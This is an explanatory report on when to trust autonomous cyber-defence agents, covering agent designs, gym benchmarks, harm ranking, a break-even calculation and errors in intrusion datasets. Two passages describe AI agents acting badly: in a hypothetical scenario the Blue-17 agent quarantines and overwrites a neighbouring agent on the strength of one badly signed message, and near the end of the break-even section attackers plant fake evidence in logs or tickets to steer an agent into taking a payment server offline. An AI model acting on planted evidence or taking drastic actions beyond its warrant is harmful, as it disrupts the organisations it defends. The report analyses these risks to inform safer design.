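# Trust in autonomous cyber defence: training data, feedback, constraints and the evidence for delegating response

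## What an autonomous defensive agent is, and what it means to trust one

An autonomous defensive agent is software that observes a computer network, chooses defensive actions and carries them out without a person approving each one. It might cut an infected laptop off from the office network, block traffic from a suspicious address, or wipe a server and restore it from a clean copy. Response actions are steps, like these, that change the defended system. Response authority is permission to take a given class of response actions without asking a person first.

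Lohn, Knack and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Cyber Defence*, a joint study by research centres at Georgetown University and the Alan Turing Institute, found no autonomous defensive agent in operational use. Companies have since begun to delegate parts of the work. In interviews for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), the security chief of a company with more than 150,000 employees described an application, built on a large language model, that sorts some alerts, such as those raised when one account logs in from two distant places within an implausibly short time. Sorting alerts is a much more limited task than shutting machines down, and according to *Hierarchical Agentic Incident Response with Digital-Twin-Validated Attack Inference* (2026), responding to an intrusion still depends heavily on human operators.

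### Detection and response

Lohn and colleagues distinguish autonomy for detection (spotting and analysing attacks) from autonomy for action (responding to them and recovering). Their literature review found five times as many applications in detection as in response. Kott (2023), in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent*, calls the newer kind of agent "a doer, not merely a watcher". Kott admits that the distinction is imperfect, since ordinary security tools already drop suspicious packets and quarantine files. But those tools do not compare several options, carry out a multi-step response, or repair the damage afterwards.

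The separation matters because the two jobs fail differently. A false positive is legitimate activity that the defender treats as an attack. In a detector, it wastes a few minutes of an analyst's time, but in an agent with response authority, it takes a working machine away from the person using it. A response also has more parts to get wrong. *PocketAgents* (2026) points out that a recommendation to block a suspicious host has no effect until it becomes a specific action with a specific target and scope.

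Defenders accept this extra risk mainly for speed. Hours before Russian troops entered Ukraine in February 2022, Russia released HermeticWiper, a program that makes computers unusable by deleting key software. Lohn and colleagues recount that engineers analysed it and published a way to detect it within hours, but it was still disabling Ukrainian computers at least a month later. The other reason is staffing. Kott argues that the number of systems needing protection is growing faster than the supply of experts, and that some of those systems, such as self-driving cars, will never have an expert on board. But Lohn and colleagues themselves say that autonomy adds little where speed is not the limiting factor or where existing defences already work.

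### An attack in twenty-eight seconds

From 2016 to 2019, a NATO research group developed a reference architecture, meaning a general plan of the parts such an agent needs and how they connect. *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0* (Kott, Théron and colleagues, 2019) gives AICA five functions: sensing its surroundings and working out their state, planning and selecting a response, conferring with other agents or its human controllers, executing the response, and learning from the result. An appendix follows an imaginary agent, Blue-17, through an attack on the military device it guards, with times that are illustrative rather than measured.

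Blue-17 starts with sensing, inspecting network traffic and scanning the device's logs for failed logins, abnormal crashes and unexpected gains in privilege. At 0.1 seconds, a hostile program called Red-35 gets onto the device, and Blue-17 misses it. At 0.2 seconds, Red-35 starts to act and Blue-17 notices. In the architecture, the agent detects threats by comparing the current state of its surroundings with patterns it has learned, and it starts planning when it matches a troubling one.

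Before acting alone, Blue-17 tries to collaborate. At 0.22 seconds it requests instructions from its command centre, but the enemy is disrupting communications. At three seconds it sends a message to two neighbouring agents, Blue-19 and Blue-23. Both receive it, but no reply reaches Blue-17, which stops waiting at ten seconds.

Blue-17 now has to plan for itself. The planner draws candidate responses from a stored repertoire. A selector then checks them against the agent's goals and constraints, removes steps that do not fit and adds precautions. Blue-17 is not confident in its detection, so it diverts Red-35 into a honeypot rather than deleting it. This decoy environment lets Blue-17 watch what the intruder does. Execution begins at twelve seconds. The architecture has the agent monitor whether each step ran as intended and how the step affected the surroundings, and adjust if either result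 is bad.

At 23 seconds a late reply arrives from Blue-23 with an invalid signature. Blue-17 concludes that the enemy has compromised its neighbour, quarantines it at 28 seconds and overwrites it with a fresh copy of itself. Finally, the agent learns from the episode by storing the attack, the response and the outcome, and a success can count as a reward in later training.

The honeypot deserves more trust than the attack on Blue-23 because it is a cautious response to an uncertain detection. The attack is based on one badly signed message, which a transmission fault or a forgery could also produce, so an enemy able to send such messages might trick the agent into attacking its own side. Kott and colleagues accept that an agent may break a friendly computer because the alternative on a battlefield may be death or destruction, which is seldom the case on an office network.

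### Four kinds of defender

Blue-17's designers did not specify how the agent would choose. In practice, the choice comes from one of four sources, and what needs to be checked depends on the source.

A fixed playbook is a list of rules that people wrote in advance. The first tier of *BlueSTAR* (2026), a two-tier defence system, is a playbook in which each detector responds to a single event with one set action. If a program outside the operating system reads the part of memory where Windows keeps login secrets, one detector ends the session. If an internal machine appears to be contacting an attacker's control server, another isolates the machine. Anyone can read such a rule and predict what it will do, but the rule treats a spare laptop and the payroll server the same way unless its author included an exception.

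A supervised classifier learns from examples that people have labelled as attacks or as normal activity, and returns a score for each new event. It can identify an attack but doesn't supply a countermeasure, which *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) gives as the drawback of classifiers. Somebody has to decide what action follows from the score, such as isolating any machine that scores above 0.9. The classifier is trained to tell whether an event is an attack, so whoever sets the threshold must judge whether isolation is a sensible response and how much harm it would do if the classifier is wrong.

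In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total reward. It can therefore find strategies that nobody wrote down. This is useful, but it also makes the agent harder to review, because there is no list of rules to read. In *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders*, Castro, Campbell and colleagues (2025) add that these agents transfer poorly to other networks and attackers, and that realistic training environments are hard to build.

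An LLM agent uses a large language model connected to tools to make decisions. The one in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) checks logs and traffic at intervals and can respond by adding firewall rules, killing processes, changing credentials, isolating machines or setting up decoys. It needs no training on the particular network, and it can give reasons for its decisions. It can also respond differently to the same evidence, so one good performance is weaker evidence of reliability than it would be for a fixed rule.

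Castro and colleagues showed how much an LLM agent's behaviour depends on the wording of its instructions. They gave the model a text description of a simulated network's state and asked for an action and a reason in a set format. If the reply did not fit the format, the agent did nothing for that step. When they left the action "Remove" undefined, the model took it to mean disconnecting the machine, but in the simulation it meant deleting malicious processes. A team of LLM agents took about 104 times as long as a trained reinforcement-learning team to run the same experiment (4,704.6 seconds against 45.2, excluding training) and scored worse. Those were small models of early 2025, and the gap in quality has since narrowed. The survey *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) reports that a purely LLM-based defender, without retraining, matched the strongest reinforcement-learning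 agent submitted to CAGE 2, a well-known competition.

Builders increasingly combine these kinds of agent in one system, and evidence about one part of such a system does not apply to the whole. BlueSTAR runs its fixed detectors first and passes their decisions to an LLM agent, which considers what to add. *Hierarchical Agentic Incident Response* combines LLM agents with a planner and an emulated copy of the network. Its recovery success rate was 18 to 31 percentage points higher than that of the leading language models used as baselines.

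### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning runs as a loop. At each step, the agent receives an observation, such as a list of machines with signs of intrusion. Its policy, usually a neural network, turns the observation into an action. The computer network then changes, partly because of that action and partly because of what attackers and users do. A reward function returns a number, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions leading to higher total reward become more likely.

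The agent maximises the discounted return, which is a weighted total of all rewards still to come:

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k+1}$$

Here $r_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ ($0 \le \gamma < 1$) sets how much later rewards count. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a penalty ten steps later counts about a third as much as an immediate one. Because the total includes future rewards, an agent can learn to accept a small disruption now, such as taking a machine out of service, to avoid greater harm later, but only for the kinds of disruption and harm that the designers included in the reward.

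Agents that learn by trial and error must make a great many errors. In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) trained agents for between 0.5 and 2.5 million steps on simulated networks of 2 to 50 machines. No company could let an untrained agent practise like that on live systems, so researchers use cyber gyms, which are simulated networks where agents train and are scored against simulated attackers.

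### Yawning Titan and CAGE 2

Two gyms account for much of the published evidence. Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory built Yawning Titan, the simpler of them, which Andrew, Spillard and colleagues (2022), in *Developing Optimal Causal Cyber-Defence Agents via Cyber Security Simulation*, introduced. It represents a network as a graph: each node is a machine, each line a possible connection. A node has a vulnerability score and can be isolated or compromised, and the defender may not see every compromise. The defender can scan for intruders, reduce a node's vulnerability, remove the attacker, reset a node, place decoys, and isolate or reconnect nodes. The attacker moves first in each step. An ordinary attack by an attacker of skill $s$ on a node of vulnerability $v$ gets the score

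$$A = \frac{100\,s^2}{s + (1 - v)}$$

and succeeds if $A$ is at least as large as a random number between 0 and 100. An attacker of skill 0.5 thus has a 25% chance against a node of vulnerability 0.5, and a 50% chance against a node of vulnerability 1.

The gym leaves out operating systems, passwords and network protocols so that researchers can try new methods quickly. The review *Automated Cyber Defence* (2023) criticises the gym's actions as unrealistic. Bates and colleagues simplified the gym further for their experiments. Their machines form a single line, the attacker enters at a fixed point and attacks in 90% of steps, and every attack succeeds. The defender can scan or restore, and in some runs it can also use decoys.

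CybORG, from Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, models more of each machine, including its operating system and users. It hosts a series of public competitions called the CAGE Challenges, and the second, CAGE 2, became a standard test. The CAGE 2 network has 13 machines in three subnets separated by firewalls. The user subnet has five machines, the enterprise subnet has three plus one for the defender, and the operational subnet has four, including the server that keeps a factory running. The attacker starts with full control of one user machine, from which the defender can never evict it, and tries to reach and disrupt that server.

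On the way, the attacker must find machines and the services they run, exploit a weakness and raise its privileges. The defender can do nothing, monitor the whole network, or choose one of eleven commands for a particular machine: analyse it, remove an intruder, restore it, or set up one of eight decoys. With 13 machines, that gives 2 + (13 × 11) = 145 actions, according to *Structural Generalization in Autonomous Cyber Incident Response with Message-Passing Neural Networks* (2024). Removing an intruder works only if it has not yet gained full control, while restoring the machine works even after that but carries a penalty.

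There are three scripted attackers. B-line knows the layout and takes the shortest route to the server; Meander knows nothing and tries to take every machine in a subnet before moving on; Sleep never attacks, and so tests whether a defender leaves a quiet network alone. The defender's reward at each step is

$$R = -0.1\,(h - 1) - v - b - 10\,m$$

where $h$ is the number of ordinary hosts under the attacker's full control (less the one it always holds), $v$ the number of servers under such control, $b$ equals 1 if the defender restored a machine, and $m$ equals 1 if the attacker disrupted the operational server. The best possible score is zero.

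These numbers shape an agent's behaviour. Suppose an intruder holds one extra user machine and would never spread from it. Restoring the machine brings a single penalty of 1. Leaving it brings a penalty of 0.1 at every step, which over 100 steps comes to a discounted total of about 0.5 if $\gamma$ is 0.8, about 1 if it is 0.9, and about 6.3 if it is 0.99. Under the same reward function, an agent with a $\gamma$ of 0.8 would therefore do best to tolerate the intruder, and one with a $\gamma$ of 0.99 would do best to evict it.

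Kiely and colleagues evaluated 16 of the 18 submitted agents over 1,000 episodes for each attacker and episode length. The most capable agents used several specialised policies and a selector that chose among them according to the attacker it recognised. One such entry, with some handwritten rules added, averaged about −14 against B-line and −17 against Meander over 100 steps. These are modest programs, and Lohn and colleagues found that the winning entry used only 36 of the available actions. The gym also had bugs. *CybORG++* (2024) lists decoys that the gym mixed up, intrusions that never appeared in the defender's observations, and penalties that only certain kinds of attack reliably triggered. Bates and colleagues used MiniCAGE, a version without these bugs, with only the B-line attacker. Even an agent trained in a gym without bugs can fail on a real network because of the sim-to-real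 gap, the difference between a simulated network and a real one.

### Harm, and evidence for trust

Ligo, Kott and Linkov (2021), in the *Computer* magazine article *Autonomous Cyber Defense Introduces Risk*, accepted that manual defences may be unable to respond in real time at the scale required, but warned that autonomous defence is itself a source of danger. A company that installs an autonomous agent removes some risks and takes on others, so the purchase is justified only if the agent removes more risk than it adds.

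An agent can cause four kinds of harm. Functional harm occurs when it stops a service that was under no real threat. Safety harm occurs when people get hurt, as they might if an agent defending a refinery switched off the controls that prevent an explosion. Security harm occurs when the response itself gives intruders a way in. Ethical harm occurs when, for example, biased training data leads an agent to protect some groups of people at the expense of others. One action can cause several kinds of harm, as when isolating a hospital's medication system stops a service and endangers patients.

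The article identifies three places where designers can shape an agent's behaviour: the data it learns from, the feedback it gets in training, and the constraints on what it may do. The three researchers went further in a chapter on risk management for a book edited by Kott. Kott's introduction likens the agent to a robot that "must be given a chain saw". The chapter favours these design-time controls partly because a person who intervenes during a fast response may make matters worse. On this view, a constraint is a human-written rule that aborts or reverses an action regardless of what the agent has learned. The article and chapter offer a framework for thinking about the problem, but they do not measure how much harm any of the three controls prevents.

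Trust in such an agent is best defined as reliance that evidence justifies, for a specific action under specific conditions. It differs from a user's feeling of confidence, which can be higher or lower than the evidence justifies. An LLM agent that explains each decision fluently may raise confidence without being right any more often, and a playbook with a long clean record may still make its owner nervous. Kott expects people to come to trust agents gradually, by watching them over many events until they appear to do the right things for the right reasons. That fairly describes how confidence grows, but whether it amounts to evidence depends on which events people watched and whether anyone checked afterwards that the machines the agent isolated had really been under attack.

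Saying "we trust the agent" can hide the difference between tasks where a company has good evidence for relying on it and tasks where it has almost none. Suppose a company's agent can isolate office laptops and the server that takes customers' payments. If investigators have confirmed a year of its laptop isolations as correct, the company has good grounds to rely on it for laptops, as long as the attacks and the staff's habits stay much the same. But those isolations show almost nothing about how well the agent would handle the payment server, where normal traffic looks different and a mistake stops sales.

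Lohn and colleagues interviewed government and industry experts, who asked for agents that log their decisions, resist tampering, and let people redirect them or shut them down. These features let people gather evidence and limit the damage from a mistake, but an agent with all of them can still isolate the wrong machine. Lohn and colleagues therefore recommend setting targets for capability and trustworthiness according to the risk of the decisions an agent is allowed to make, so an agent that can isolate a laptop need not meet the same standard of proof as one that can isolate a payment server.

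## Ranking defensive actions by the harm they do when wrong

To set those standards, the company first lists everything the agent can do, including commands that nobody expects it to use. For each action, the company then works out how many people and systems it would affect if the agent used it on a healthy machine, whether and how quickly someone could reverse it, and whether it would affect people outside the organisation. The table ranks six actions for the company with the laptops and the payment server, from least to most harmful, assuming that its agent could do more than isolate machines.

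| Action taken by mistake | Reach | Reversible? | Time to undo | Effect outside the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give an analyst a wrong summary of the logs | One analyst | Yes | Minutes | None |
| Isolate one laptop | One employee | Yes | Minutes | Rarely any |
| Block a web address | Everyone who uses the site | Yes | Minutes, once someone notices | Perhaps a supplier |
| Disable an employee's account | One employee, on every system | Yes | Up to an hour | Customers whom the employee serves |
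| Isolate the payment server | All sales | The connection, but not the lost sales | Minutes to reconnect, hours to sort out failed payments | Every customer trying to pay |
| Wipe the payment server and restore it from a backup | All sales and recent records | Not for data newer than the backup | Hours or days | The same customers, some with missing records |

An action can rate as mild in one column and severe in another. Reconnecting the payment server takes about as long as reconnecting a laptop, but customers go elsewhere while it is offline. Ranking an action by its worst column is safer than using an average, because in an average a quick technical fix can offset a wide reach. The time to undo an action also includes the time it takes to notice the mistake. An employee whose laptop loses its connection calls the help desk immediately, but a blocked address that only the monthly invoicing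 program uses could go unnoticed for weeks.

The same command can belong in different rows depending on its target. If one of the laptops also runs the script that sends out invoices, isolating it affects far more than one employee. A company that doesn't know about the script will put the laptop in the wrong row. Computer Weekly's *Assume autonomy* argues more generally that an organisation without a clear view of its systems cannot safely automate decisions about them.

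Security staff can't fill in the whole table themselves. Sasha Slankamenac, who leads AI work at the technology firm Dariel, says in an IT-Online article that an organisation's leaders have to decide which processes must not be interrupted. Slankamenac would let an agent gather evidence or isolate a single machine with little or no approval. It would have less authority over actions that are harder to reverse, have wider effects or change who has access to what, and some actions would be off-limits.

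### Why defenders cannot copy attackers

Dave Chismon, chief technology officer for architecture at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), addresses the same problem in the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (September 2026). He starts from the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are all technical and defenders' problems are all political. "Political" here refers to organisational questions of who bears the disruption, who has to agree to it and who takes the blame.

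Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, sets out Chismon's argument that a person has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it. Automated tools do well when they get a clear signal of success, and an attacker's program gets one because an exploit either works or fails. Defence often has no such signal. If nothing bad happens after an agent blocks an address, the block may have stopped an attack or there may have been no attack to stop. A failed attack also usually does the attacker little harm, whereas a defender works on live systems, where a bad patch can take down the connection that remote staff depend on. Chismon adds that some board members would see little difference between an attack that takes down the company's IT and a botched defence that does the same.

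Security teams have long limited the harm from mistakes by keeping risky work away from live systems. According to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, they test applications before launch and export data from live systems to a separate platform, where analysts look for intruders. They cannot move response elsewhere in the same way, because isolating a copy of the payment server would not protect the real one.

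Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that attackers are less free than Chismon suggests. In Global Security Mag's *AI set to help cyber attackers more than defenders*, Krell says that an attacker's agent may scan the wrong target or leave evidence that leads to an arrest, while an engineer whose agent breaks a connection faces at worst a disciplinary hearing or a lawsuit. The risk of arrest constrains criminals within reach of the police, but it has less effect on the state-sponsored groups that, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), already use AI agents to break into networks.

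Krell's practical proposal fits Chismon's argument better than the objection does. An organisation would approve classes of low-risk, reversible actions in advance, each with a named owner for the affected systems and a tested way to undo the action. Someone would weigh each class beforehand and answer for it, without having to approve every case. People would still approve any action with a broad or uncertain effect.

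Requiring a person to approve each action has become riskier. In September, Martin wrote that nobody had yet observed a rise in attacks to match the record rate at which software makers were issuing patches. By November, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had responded to numerous intrusions by attackers using AI agents, including some at federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. In such an intrusion, attackers can steal data within minutes of first getting in. Florian Roth, head of research at Nextron Systems, told Help Net Security that an alert can arrive in seconds, while the decision to take a production system offline can still take an hour. Roth suggests removing services and features that people don't need, so that attackers have fewer targets and defenders face fewer such decisions.

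### The NCSC's framework and its call for proof

Chismon has a framework for estimating how risky a defensive action is. Martin lists its factors as reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Donald McFarlane, a board member of the security firm Xcape, lists them in Global Security Mag as potency, scope, criticality, rollout confidence and recoverability, which look like the same five factors under other names.

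Separating reach from impact helps in ranking actions that affect many machines slightly or one machine severely. Closing an unused network port on a thousand laptops has almost no impact despite its wide reach, while wiping a server does severe harm to one machine. Criticality depends on what the machine is for. Rik Ferguson of the security company Forescout warns in Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments* that in hospitals, factories and public services, a wrong defensive action can be as disruptive as the attack.

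Predictability is the easiest factor to leave out of a table like the one above, because each row is written as if the company knows what the action will do. Isolating a laptop has a fairly predictable effect, but a new firewall rule on an old network may cut a connection that nobody documented, in which case the row for that rule is wrong.

According to ITPro, the lowest-risk actions under the framework are often those that advise a person without changing the system. Chismon suggests that organisations start with these, for example by having AI summarise reports about current threats. This is sensible, but it gives up most of the speed that makes an autonomous agent attractive.

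Chismon also wants research into how to prove deterministically that supposedly low-risk actions really are low-risk, rather than inferring it from a good record so far. One example is using AI to analyse traffic logs and show conclusively that an organisation knows every route by which its clients connect. The other is using AI to take a program apart and show exactly which network calls it could ever make. With either proof, an agent could block all other routes or calls with no risk of breaking anything.

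The second example is more promising. Logs include only the connections made during recording, so they can miss a route that an auditor uses once a year. Analysing the program itself can cover calls it has never made. The resulting list of calls doesn't need to be exact, which no method can guarantee for every possible program. If the list is proven to include every call the program could make, blocking all other calls cannot break the program, even if the list is too long. The proof holds only until someone updates the program or changes its settings.

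In October 2026 the NCSC added a chapter on AI to its book of open research problems. The agency is building Cyber Shield, a planned system of AI agents that would find and fix weaknesses across government networks and critical infrastructure. Chismon nonetheless says that agentic defence is not yet ready for organisations to rely on, and that the problem of making autonomous defensive actions safe enough to deploy is still unsolved.

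### Outages caused by defensive tools

Chismon's examples of harm are hypothetical, but ordinary security tools have caused large outages, and the time it took to undo them varied enormously.

The best-known case is the faulty update that the security company CrowdStrike sent out on 19 July 2024 to software that runs deep inside Windows to detect attacks. By Microsoft's estimate, 8.5 million computers crashed, and airlines, banks and hospitals lost services. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers could not stay running long enough to receive the correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand, one at a time. About ten days later, the company reported that roughly 99% of its Windows installations were running again.

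On 18 November 2025, Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, had an outage that began with its bot-detection tool. The tool relies on a file, refreshed every few minutes, that lists the features its machine-learning model uses to score visitors. According to Cloudflare, a change to database permissions filled the file with duplicate entries and pushed it past a size limit, and the software that read it crashed across the network. Engineers at first suspected an attack. Most traffic resumed after about three hours, and all systems were back to normal after just under six.

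Cloudflare caused its next large outage, on 5 December 2025, while adjusting its web firewall to protect customers from attacks on a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular set of tools for building websites. An internal testing tool could not handle the adjustment, so engineers switched the tool off, which triggered an old bug in the firewall code. About 28% of the web traffic that Cloudflare handles failed for about 25 minutes, until the engineers reversed the change.

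People or conventional software made these mistakes, not autonomous agents. A much older failure comes closer to what an agent might do. In April 2010, an update caused McAfee's antivirus program to mistake a vital Windows file, svchost.exe, for a virus. The program quarantined the file, as it was designed to do with viruses, and computers running Windows XP lost their network connections or restarted repeatedly. The error was an ordinary false positive, but it caused an outage because the program had permission to act on it on every affected machine at once.

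The difference between 25 minutes and ten days was mostly due to whether the repair could reach the broken machines. Cloudflare's engineers could reverse their change from a central system that was still working, while CrowdStrike's update had disabled the computers that needed the correction. Similarly, if an agent isolates a laptop by mistake, administrators can undo it remotely as long as the agent has left open the connection they use to manage the laptop; otherwise, someone has to find the laptop and fix it in person.

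### The break-even rule

A ranking shows which mistakes would hurt most, but whether an action is worth taking also depends on how likely the agent is to be right. Suppose a detector raises an alarm about a machine, and let $p$ be the probability that a real attack is behind it. Let $W$ be the cost of acting when there is no attack, and $M$ the loss that the action prevents when there is one. (Isolating a machine disrupts work even when the agent is right, so $M$ should be the loss prevented minus the cost of that disruption.) On average, acting gains $pM$ and costs $(1-p)W$. It pays when the gain is larger:

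$$pM > (1-p)W \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{W}{W+M}$$

The fraction on the right is the break-even probability. If a wrong action does as much harm as a correct one prevents, the agent should act only when an attack is more likely than not. If a wrong action does only a ninth as much harm, the agent should act once the probability of an attack exceeds 10%.

The probability $p$ is usually much lower than the quality of the detector suggests. Suppose the company's detector makes 100,000 checks a day and 10 of them concern compromised machines. The base rate, the share of all examined events that really are attacks, is then 0.01%. The detector catches 99% of the real cases and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest, so in a day it raises

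$$10 \times 0.99 = 9.9 \text{ right alarms} \quad\text{and}\quad 99{,}990 \times 0.001 \approx 100 \text{ wrong ones.}$$

So only 9% of the roughly 110 alarms are correct. The detector rarely flags a given healthy machine, but there are so many healthy machines that false alarms outnumber real attacks by ten to one.

Now apply the rule to the agent's two actions, assuming that the 9% holds for both kinds of machine.

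| | Laptop | Payment server |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a wrong isolation, $W$ | £500 | £200,000 |
| Loss prevented by a right one, $M$ | £50,000 | £1,000,000 |
| Break-even probability | 1% | 17% |
| Probability that an alarm is right | 9% | 9% |
| Average result of acting on an alarm | Gain of about £4,050 | Loss of about £92,000 |

The agent should therefore isolate laptops on these alarms and leave the decision about the payment server to a person. Correctly isolating the server prevents twenty times as much harm as correctly isolating a laptop, but wrongly isolating it does 400 times as much harm as wrongly isolating a laptop.

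The company would have to reduce false positives to justify isolating the server. Catching every real attack would raise the share of alarms that are correct only from 9.0% to 9.1%. Cutting the false-positive rate from 0.1% to just under 0.05% would raise it to the required 17%.

The laptop result may be harder to accept than it looks, because it means cutting off about 100 innocent employees a day to stop about 10 attacks. Slankamenac suggests that leaders might tolerate an agent that is wrong in perhaps one or two percent of its actions, but this one would be wrong in 91%. For 98% of its alarms to be right, the detector could flag only about two healthy machines in a million, 500 times fewer than it does now. Slankamenac's figure is an opinion rather than a measurement, but it suggests that £500 may understate the cost of a wrong isolation once they happen every day and staff start looking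 for ways around the agent.

### Where the rule can mislead

The laptop calculation compares acting with doing nothing. In most companies the alternative is to wait for an analyst, so $M$ should be the extra loss that occurs during the wait. If an analyst would look at the alarm within twenty minutes, and an intruder could do only £5,000 of damage in that time, the break-even probability rises from 1% to 9.1%. That is slightly more than the 9.0% chance that the alarm is right, so letting the agent act alone is no longer justified. If analysts go home at six and the next one arrives at eight in the morning, letting the agent take the same action on the same laptop is justified overnight.

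The costs are also estimates, and a typical cost can be far below the average. Suppose that 99 in 100 wrong laptop isolations cost £500 each, and the hundredth affects a machine running something important and costs £500,000. The average cost of a mistake is then nearly £5,500, and the break-even probability becomes 9.9%, which the company's alarms don't reach. If the agent made only a few mistakes in a year and each cost £500, the company would learn little about this risk.

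The base rate can also change. If only 1 check in 100,000 on a given day involves a compromised machine, fewer than 1% of alarms are correct, and isolating laptops does slightly more harm than it prevents, even using the original estimates of harm. The payment server is a single machine with its own traffic, so a network-wide average may be a poor guide to it on any day.

Adding up the cost of mistakes one by one works only if they happen separately. If a software update makes 1,000 healthy laptops look infected in the same minute and an agent isolates them all, the cost will be far more than 1,000 times £500, because employees can't borrow a colleague's machine and whole departments stop working. The McAfee failure followed this pattern, which is one reason to cap the number of machines an agent may isolate at once and to make isolations expire automatically.

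Correlated errors also make confirmation by a second detector less useful. If two equally good detectors made independent errors, an alarm from both would be right 99% of the time, easily enough to justify isolating the payment server. But both might react to the same harmless nightly backup. If the second detector repeated half of the first one's false alarms, a joint alarm would be right only 16.4% of the time, just below the break-even point for isolating the server.

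Finally, the 9% applies to alarms that arise in the ordinary way, but an attacker can stage one. An agent reads logs, emails and support tickets, and Slankamenac warns that attackers will write some of these to push the agent towards a particular action. An attacker who cannot break into the payment server may still be able to fake signs of a break-in and get the agent to take the server offline. Although the attacker is real, isolating the server prevents no loss and causes £200,000 of damage, as the attacker intended. Demanding stronger evidence before acting helps only if the attacker cannot forge that evidence too.

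## Checking the recorded data an agent learned from

The break-even calculation assumed that the detector catches 99% of compromised machines and wrongly flags 0.1% of healthy ones. Vendors get such figures by running a detector on recorded activity that somebody has already sorted into attacks and normal use. If the records are old, wrongly sorted or from a very different network, the figures may not hold for the company's own laptops. The detector may also be worse than it should be, because it learned from records with the same faults.

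### From raw records to labelled examples

Network detectors usually work on flows rather than raw packets. A program groups the packets from each connection between two machines into a flow and computes around 80 statistics for it, such as its duration and the number of packets in each direction. Someone then labels each flow as benign or as a named attack. Logs go through similar steps. Each login or program start becomes a row of values, often labelled with the verdict an analyst reached when closing the case. If the analyst missed an attack, the detector learns to treat it as normal.

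Labels for malware samples often come from existing antivirus products. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018), a study of Android malware detectors, used verdicts from VirusTotal, a service that scans each file with many antivirus programs. The study treated an app as malware if at least four programs flagged it and as harmless if none did, and left out the roughly 13% in between. An agent in use has to decide about those doubtful apps too, so a test without them is easier than real use. Because antivirus verdicts take about a year to settle, the newest malware also has the least reliable labels.

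Real companies seldom publish their traffic, so most public recordings come from small test networks. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) reports that CICIDS2017, a still widely used recording from the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity, covers 40 hours over five days. Software imitated office workers while attack tools ran against the machines. The recording contains few serious attacks. Only 11 of its more than 2.8 million flows are attacks using Heartbleed, a flaw that let outsiders read a server's memory.

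Records of defensive actions that did harm are even scarcer, and Ligo and colleagues suspect no labelled collection of them exists. An agent can therefore learn from recordings what past attacks looked like, but not what happens when it isolates a healthy payment server.

### An audit of CICIDS2017

In *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen (2021) examined the original packets of CICIDS2017 and the program that turned them into flows. A TCP connection normally ends only after both sides have signalled that they have finished. The program ended the flow at the first signal, so the last few packets became a second flow with the same label. These leftover flows made up 25.9% of the dataset.

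The dataset's creators had also labelled every flow between an attacking machine and its victim during a set period as an attack, without checking its contents. In many of these flows, the attacker never sent any data. After the audit, the number of flows labelled as brute-force attacks on a website fell from 1,507 to 151. Flows labelled as botnet traffic, meaning traffic from infected machines under remote control, fell from 1,956 to 738, largely because two in three of the infected machines' attempts to reach their controller had failed. Altogether, Engelen and colleagues rebuilt or relabelled more than 20% of the dataset.

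They then trained a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees that vote, on the original data and again on the corrected data. Its overall accuracy was 99% both times, because most of the records are benign traffic, which is easy to recognise. But the share of botnet flows it caught rose from 45% to 99%. With the original labels, the classifier had learned to recognise failed connections rather than botnet traffic, and connections fail on any office network for harmless reasons. Part of the rise comes from the change in the test, which no longer counts those failed connections as attacks.

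In *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets*, Liu, Engelen and colleagues (2022) documented many more errors in CICIDS2017 and its 2018 successor, CSE-CIC-IDS2018, and released a rebuilt version of the data. In *Errors in the CICIDS2017 Dataset*, Lanvin, Gimenez and colleagues (2023) found duplicated packets and attacks that nobody had labelled correctly. A vendor that quotes a score on CICIDS2017 should therefore say which version it used and give the result for each type of attack.

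### Copies shared by training and test data

A test score can't predict how a detector will handle new examples if the test set contains copies of the training examples. Malware collections are full of copies because attackers release the same program in many slightly different versions.

In *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks*, Larson and Leach (2026) audited ten datasets for a technique that draws a program's bytes as a picture and classifies the picture. Dataset builders usually remove duplicates by comparing file hashes, which are fingerprints that change if any part of a file changes. Two Android apps that differ only in their signing certificate have different hashes but identical code and pictures. In one dataset with no repeated hashes, 14.9% of the test pictures were identical to a training picture. In another dataset, 50.6% of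 the test pictures had an exact or near copy in the training set.

When Larson and Leach removed the near-copies and retrained the classifiers, accuracy fell by 3.7 to 10.5 percentage points on five of the seven datasets they could test this way. The change on the other two was not statistically significant. To check whether the smaller training set explained the fall, they also enlarged a training set with extra copies of its own pictures, but accuracy did not improve. The lost accuracy had come from test pictures that the classifier had in effect already seen.

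The amount of duplication also depends on how the data represents each program. In one collection, 19.7% of programs had near-copies when represented as pictures, but only 2.2% did when represented as lists of measured features. Removing the copies from the feature lists did not reduce accuracy. A duplicate check therefore has to examine the data in the form that the model receives. Network traffic needs checking for duplicates too. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026) removed 384,774 flows, 18% of the total, from a corrected version of CICIDS2017, and all but 28 of them were exact copies of other flows.

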